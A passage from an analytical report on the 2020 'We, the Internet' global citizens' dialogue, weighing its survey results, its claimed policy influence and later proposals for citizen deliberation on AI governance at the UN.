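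The technical community came next, followed by civil society at 70.1 per cent, ordinary citizens, regional organisations, national governments and the private sector. Every group had the support of at least half the participants. The organisers and several panellists took this as strong support for the multistakeholder model, and participants clearly did not want to exclude anyone. But participants could support every group without choosing between them, so the reported answers do not show whose view they thought should prevail when companies, governments and citizens disagree.

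Erlingur Erlingsson of Facebook welcomed participants' high ranking of researchers, which he saw as a wish for decisions based on evidence. That interpretation seems reasonable, and Fijian participants also had more confidence in researchers than in any other group. Universities ran some of the dialogues and many participants were students, which may have raised confidence in researchers. Fijian participants also wanted public institutions to have a role, and 40.4 per cent absolutely agreed that the United Nations should take care of the internet.

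The largest majority, 87.1 per cent, wanted citizens' dialogues to become a normal part of decision-making on the internet's future. Vergne conceded in the 2021 IGF session that this answer was biased because participants had just been through such a dialogue. They were also mostly volunteers, and the briefing had told them that citizens "should have a say". The figure shows that participants thought the exercise worthwhile, which was not certain after a full day of unfamiliar material, but it doesn't measure how many other people would want governments to spend money on it.

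### What people learned

The organisers presented the dialogue as a way for participants to learn as well as a way to collect their opinions. After the data session, 66 per cent of participants said they understood data better, 53.9 per cent said they would share less of it, and 23.2 per cent said they would go on as before. Missions Publiques called the answer on sharing less data "overwhelmingly yes", but 53.9 per cent is a modest majority. After the session on disinformation, 83 per cent said they would be more cautious about what they read, hear or share online.

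The figures were higher in Fiji, where 84 per cent of participants said they understood better how to handle data and 77 per cent planned to share less of it. About 93 per cent said they would be more cautious about information they received, and about 90 per cent said the same about what they published or forwarded.

These are all participants' own judgements, made on the spot. After hours of hearing about the risks of disinformation, people would probably not tell the organisers that they planned to be careless. Good intentions also fade, and a promise to share less data is hard to keep when work, school and friends all depend on the same services. The organisers would have had to contact participants again months later to find out whether their behaviour had changed.

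Sharing less data is a doubtful measure of learning. A participant who understood the briefing's point about relatives' DNA and insurance might reasonably conclude that individual caution achieves little and that the rules need to change. That participant could have learned more than one who deleted an app.

A comparison group would have made the evidence much stronger. The organisers could have recruited extra people in the same way and given them the questionnaires at the start and end of a day without the videos or discussions. If the participants' answers changed more than the comparison group's, the dialogue would be the likely reason. A short factual test would also have measured learning better than asking people whether they knew more. Without either, the self-reports show that participants felt they had learned something. That is plausible, since some of the topics were new to them,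 but the self-reports don't show how much they learned.

Participants in Fiji answered one question about the internet as a whole both in the morning and at the end of the day. The share who called it equally an opportunity and a threat was 64 per cent the first time and 64.6 per cent the second, yet 84.8 per cent said they had changed their minds about certain topics during the day.

These results are compatible, because someone can change their mind about anonymity or data brokers without changing their overall view of the internet. The totals can also stay stable when many individuals change their answers, since some may move away from the middle answer while others move to it. The published percentages are consistent with about 99 people answering each time. If the same people answered both times, anywhere from about six to about 70 of them could have changed their answer. Finding the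 actual number would require comparing each person's two questionnaires.

One total that did change was the share of Fijians who saw the internet as more an opportunity than a threat. It rose from 20.2 to 26.3 per cent, the same direction as in the 2019 workshops. The rise amounts to only about six people, and without a comparison group it could be due to chance or to the good mood at the end of a sociable day. Still, it suggests that hours of discussion about surveillance, false information and AI did not make the participants more pessimistic about the internet.

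## What decision-makers did with the results

### The IGF session and the officials' undertakings

Missions Publiques planned to bring the results to officials while they were working on related policies. In its proposal for the IGF session, it named Germany's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2020 and the UN's meetings that September. But the dialogue took place in October, too late for the UN meetings, and the final results report did not appear until December, the last month of the German presidency.

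The main presentation of the results was a one-hour online session at the IGF on 4 November 2020. Under the proposal, people from the internet-policy community would have spent 35 minutes in groups of five, working out what the results meant for their own strategies. Instead, Antoine Vergne presented figures, eight panellists responded and the audience voted on a few of the questions. With four minutes left, three panellists had yet to speak. Officials could comment on the results but had little time to work out what to do with them.

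Simon Kreye, one of two officials who made commitments, said the German Foreign Office would use the results to inform the European debate and try to get policymakers to take them into account. He mentioned the EU's democracy action plan, due on 2 December, and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms whose first draft was due around the turn of the year. Preliminary figures were unlikely to change an action plan four weeks before publication. They had a better chance of influencing the law, because the European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate it.

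According to Participedia, the results were presented to the German government and the European Commission in late 2021, almost a year after Germany's EU Council presidency ended. Participedia doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. Influence would also be hard to trace, because participants' first choice for countering disinformation was education, and Kreye said the ministry was already running media-literacy projects abroad.

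Livia Walpen of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications supported making citizens' dialogues a regular institution, perhaps as a permanent part of the IGF, but accepted that a worldwide dialogue every year was unrealistic. The IGF transcript records a smaller proposal for a representative selection of people from every region to discuss the main themes of each annual forum.

This had not happened by the next IGF, in December 2021, where Vergne described it as a goal for 2026. According to the IGF transcript, that session began with three people in the room and three online. A faulty link had delayed the start and others joined later, but nobody who introduced themselves represented a government. In 2023, Missions Publiques was still arguing for a regular process.

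Some national partners approached politicians themselves. At the 2021 session, the organiser of the Russian dialogue described presenting its results in Moscow that February, at an event with members of parliament.

### The June dialogue and the options paper

The best evidence of influence comes from the stakeholder dialogue of June 2020, most of whose participants were already involved in internet policy. The dialogue grew out of the work of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2018 with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as co-chairs. In 2019, the panel proposed three models for international cooperation on digital policy.

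The first, IGF Plus, would keep the existing forum and add new units, including a "policy incubator" to look for gaps in regulation and help coalitions draft proposals. The second, distributed co-governance, would rely on a network of expert groups, each working on particular issues. The third, the digital commons architecture, would centre on shared norms.

On 5 and 6 June, Missions Publiques held four three-hour online sessions on these models. McCarthy and colleagues report that participants met in groups of three to six, each with two facilitators, and spoke English, French or Spanish. Anyone could register, and everyone received briefing material beforehand. Missions Publiques' *Crossed interview* reports more than 200 participants from over 80 countries. They included people from the Internet Society, ICANN and the World Economic Forum. Ninety-seven people completed the survey afterwards.

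Germany and the United Arab Emirates were responsible, with the office of a UN special adviser, for collecting views on the three models. An annex to their draft paper of 20 July, *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), lists the Missions Publiques discussion among the consultations, which also included roundtables, regional meetings and more than 30 written contributions. Guterres received the paper on 3 September, according to EuroDIG (2020), a European forum on internet governance.

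The draft also closely resembles McCarthy and colleagues' account of what the June participants recommended, in places almost word for word. Both suggest that technical and policy specialists first discuss a problem separately and then develop solutions together. Both also call for a channel between national forums and the policy incubator, and for money to be divided fairly between the global IGF and local initiatives.

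Separate consultations are unlikely to arrive at such similar wording by chance. Missions Publiques sent the recommendations to the German Foreign Ministry soon after the June meeting, so the drafters probably used them. McCarthy and colleagues' paper came out in 2021, so its wording could also have come from the drafters' text. The two governments put these three ideas among the suggestions needing further discussion, below the proposals they said had wide support.

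Vergne offered different evidence at the IGF in November, showing the headings of the stakeholder report and the options paper side by side and challenging the audience to tell them apart. Similar headings are weaker evidence than similar recommendations, because both documents dealt with the same three models and almost any consultation on the IGF would raise inclusion and funding.

The June dialogue probably had little effect on the paper's main conclusion, that reform should build on the IGF. The two governments wrote that this preference had begun to emerge at the IGF in 2019, and the UN had noted momentum behind it before the June sessions.

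### The Secretary-General's Roadmap

Missions Publiques later made a bigger claim, writing in *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on AI & the Metaverse* (2023) that the Secretary-General's office had "incorporated the Dialogue's results into its Roadmap on Digital Cooperation". In the note, "the Dialogue" refers to the 2020 dialogue.

The dialogue's results could not have influenced the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), because the citizens did not meet until October. The road map is dated 29 May 2020, and Guterres issued it on 11 June, according to the United Nations' web page about it, *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020).

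Even the stakeholder dialogue took place a week after the date on the Roadmap. In theory, someone could have added its results in the few days before publication, but the Roadmap describes discussion of the three models as still under way, with consultations expected to continue in the coming months. The June dialogue was part of those consultations. The July options paper also refers to the Roadmap as existing guidance.

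McCarthy and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the June results were "well aligned" with the Roadmap and would feed into the process around it. That fairly describes a contribution to the options paper, which Missions Publiques may later have confused with the Roadmap. The 2019 workshops did take place early enough to influence the Roadmap, but the agency's note doesn't cite any passage based on them.

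### Rwanda, Namibia and Pakistan

The same 2023 note describes successes in three countries. Missions Publiques wrote that its partnership in Rwanda contributed to a national start-up law and played "a pivotal role" in shaping the country's AI policy. In Namibia, the minister for information and communication technologies reportedly attended and publicly promised to consider the results. In Pakistan, a technology minister reportedly attended a debate with 200 citizens and expressed support for a large participatory process.

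These claims rest on Missions Publiques' own account. The note doesn't name the ministers, date the events or quote any passage in a law or policy that came from a dialogue. The options paper is better evidence because two governments named the June discussion in their own document. A similar acknowledgement in Rwanda's AI policy would confirm that the partner took part, but showing that its role was pivotal would require comparing drafts from before and after its involvement.

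The claim about AI is the more plausible of the two about Rwanda. AI was on the common agenda in 2020, and a Rwandan partner had already held one of the 2019 workshops. The common agenda had no session on start-ups, so any influence on the start-up law probably came through a national session or the partner's contacts with officials. In that case, the partner could have influenced the law even if the citizens' answers had no effect.

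In Namibia and Pakistan, a minister's attendance may have encouraged participants and helped the partner get a hearing later, but attending is far from making a decision. A minister can also keep a promise to consider the results by reading them and changing nothing.

The note also states that 98 per cent of participants would change their behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the published answers from 2020, in which nearly a quarter said they would go on handling data as before. The 98 per cent might count any change on any subject, but the note doesn't explain the figure. This discrepancy and the mistake about the Roadmap are reasons to seek outside confirmation of the national claims too.

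### The planned successors

According to Participedia, Missions Publiques planned to hold a global citizens' assembly on the future of the internet and a global dialogue on the Global Digital Compact between 2022 and 2025. UN member states adopted the compact, an agreement on digital policy, in September 2024. At the IGF in 2021, Vergne spoke of activities in 2022 and a major new round of dialogues in 2023 or 2024, with results ready for 2025, when the UN was due to review its work on the information society.

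By 2023, the plan had become a dialogue on AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The metaverse was included partly to interest people in harder subjects, such as internet access, AI and governance. Missions Publiques planned pilots in five countries in October 2023, followed by dialogues in about 70 countries in June 2024. Representatives of the local dialogues would also meet regionally or globally to combine their results. These meetings would have addressed a limitation of the 2020 design, which gave people from different countries no meeting where they could respond to each other.

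The 2023 note drew lessons from the 2020 dialogue but did not mention a completed assembly or a dialogue on the Compact, so probably neither had taken place by then. It is unclear whether the pilots on AI and the metaverse went ahead. The dialogue planned for 70 countries in 2024 seems unlikely to have happened, because a 2026 submission to the UN lists We, the Internet as a precedent for global deliberation on AI but lists no later edition. The submission also mentions a newer coalition, launched at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, that was still planning a dialogue in more than 100 countries.

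A related project did go ahead in 2023, when Missions Publiques helped the European Commission design and run a citizens' panel on virtual worlds. The panel covered only the EU, but the Commission planned to use its recommendations in a policy document due that June. No institution had similar plans for the results of the 2020 dialogue, so its organisers had to look for interested institutions after they had collected the answers.

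### Later proposals for deliberation on AI

In 2024, Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, published an options paper on global deliberation about AI. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five possible approaches:

- Citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly could meet on AI.
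- Organisers could hold a series of distributed dialogues around the world.
- Technology could help large numbers of people develop ideas together.
- Existing deliberative projects could add AI to their subjects.

The distributed dialogues are closest to the 2020 model. They let people meet near home and speak their own language, and local organisers can find participants whom a global team would miss. The paper also raises recruitment, agenda-setting and combining results as design problems, and all three caused difficulties in 2020.

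The 2026 proposals concern a "citizens' track" at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Before the meeting, Tim Davies of Connected by Data submitted *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. He asked the UN to identify questions that needed wider public discussion, then invite people around the world to form decentralised assemblies that would report to the 2027 meeting. Davies cited We, the Internet as evidence that distributed dialogue can inform technology policy.

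Davies's plan would decentralise the work further, since the UN would not need to coordinate the local dialogues as Missions Publiques did in 2020. The UN's willingness to listen would give organisers a reason to choose common questions. The process should be cheaper to expand and easier to adapt to local concerns, but the results would be even harder to compare than those of 2020.

*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three co-authors, calls on leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where they must hear and consider evidence from public deliberation. The earlier submission gives examples, such as time in the main programme and citizens' input before officials settle the agenda. It also calls for someone to track how public input affected the discussions and report back to participants. In 2020, by contrast, Missions Publiques had an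 hour at the IGF and promises from supportive officials, but no institution had agreed in advance to respond.

Davies also points to a 2025 British project in which more than 1,000 school students discussed generative AI over six weeks. The Department for Education commissioned it and, according to Davies, changed its own standards for AI in schools as a result. This is a good argument for involving the decision-maker from the start, but the example doesn't transfer easily to the UN dialogue, which is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules for governments or companies. Docking points there would guarantee citizens a hearing, but any binding decision would have to come from elsewhere.

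The submission proposes adding a global assembly to the local dialogues in the longer term. The model is a climate assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. That assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lot for more than 40 hours of learning. A small assembly with that much time could discuss issues in more depth than the 2020 dialogue, but it would reach far fewer people and give each country at most a handful of members.

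The citizens' track was still a proposal after the first UN dialogue. Its supporters published the white paper on 6 July, when the dialogue opened (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). They also presented a collection of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI (Connected by Data, 2026). Davies (2026), in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*, describes a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters to plan the next steps towards the 2027 AI summit there.

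Switzerland has continued to support the general idea. In March 2026, the democracy section of its foreign ministry was a partner in an online workshop that began this series of meetings, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The permanent place for citizens that Walpen suggested at the IGF in 2020 was now a goal for a different UN forum.
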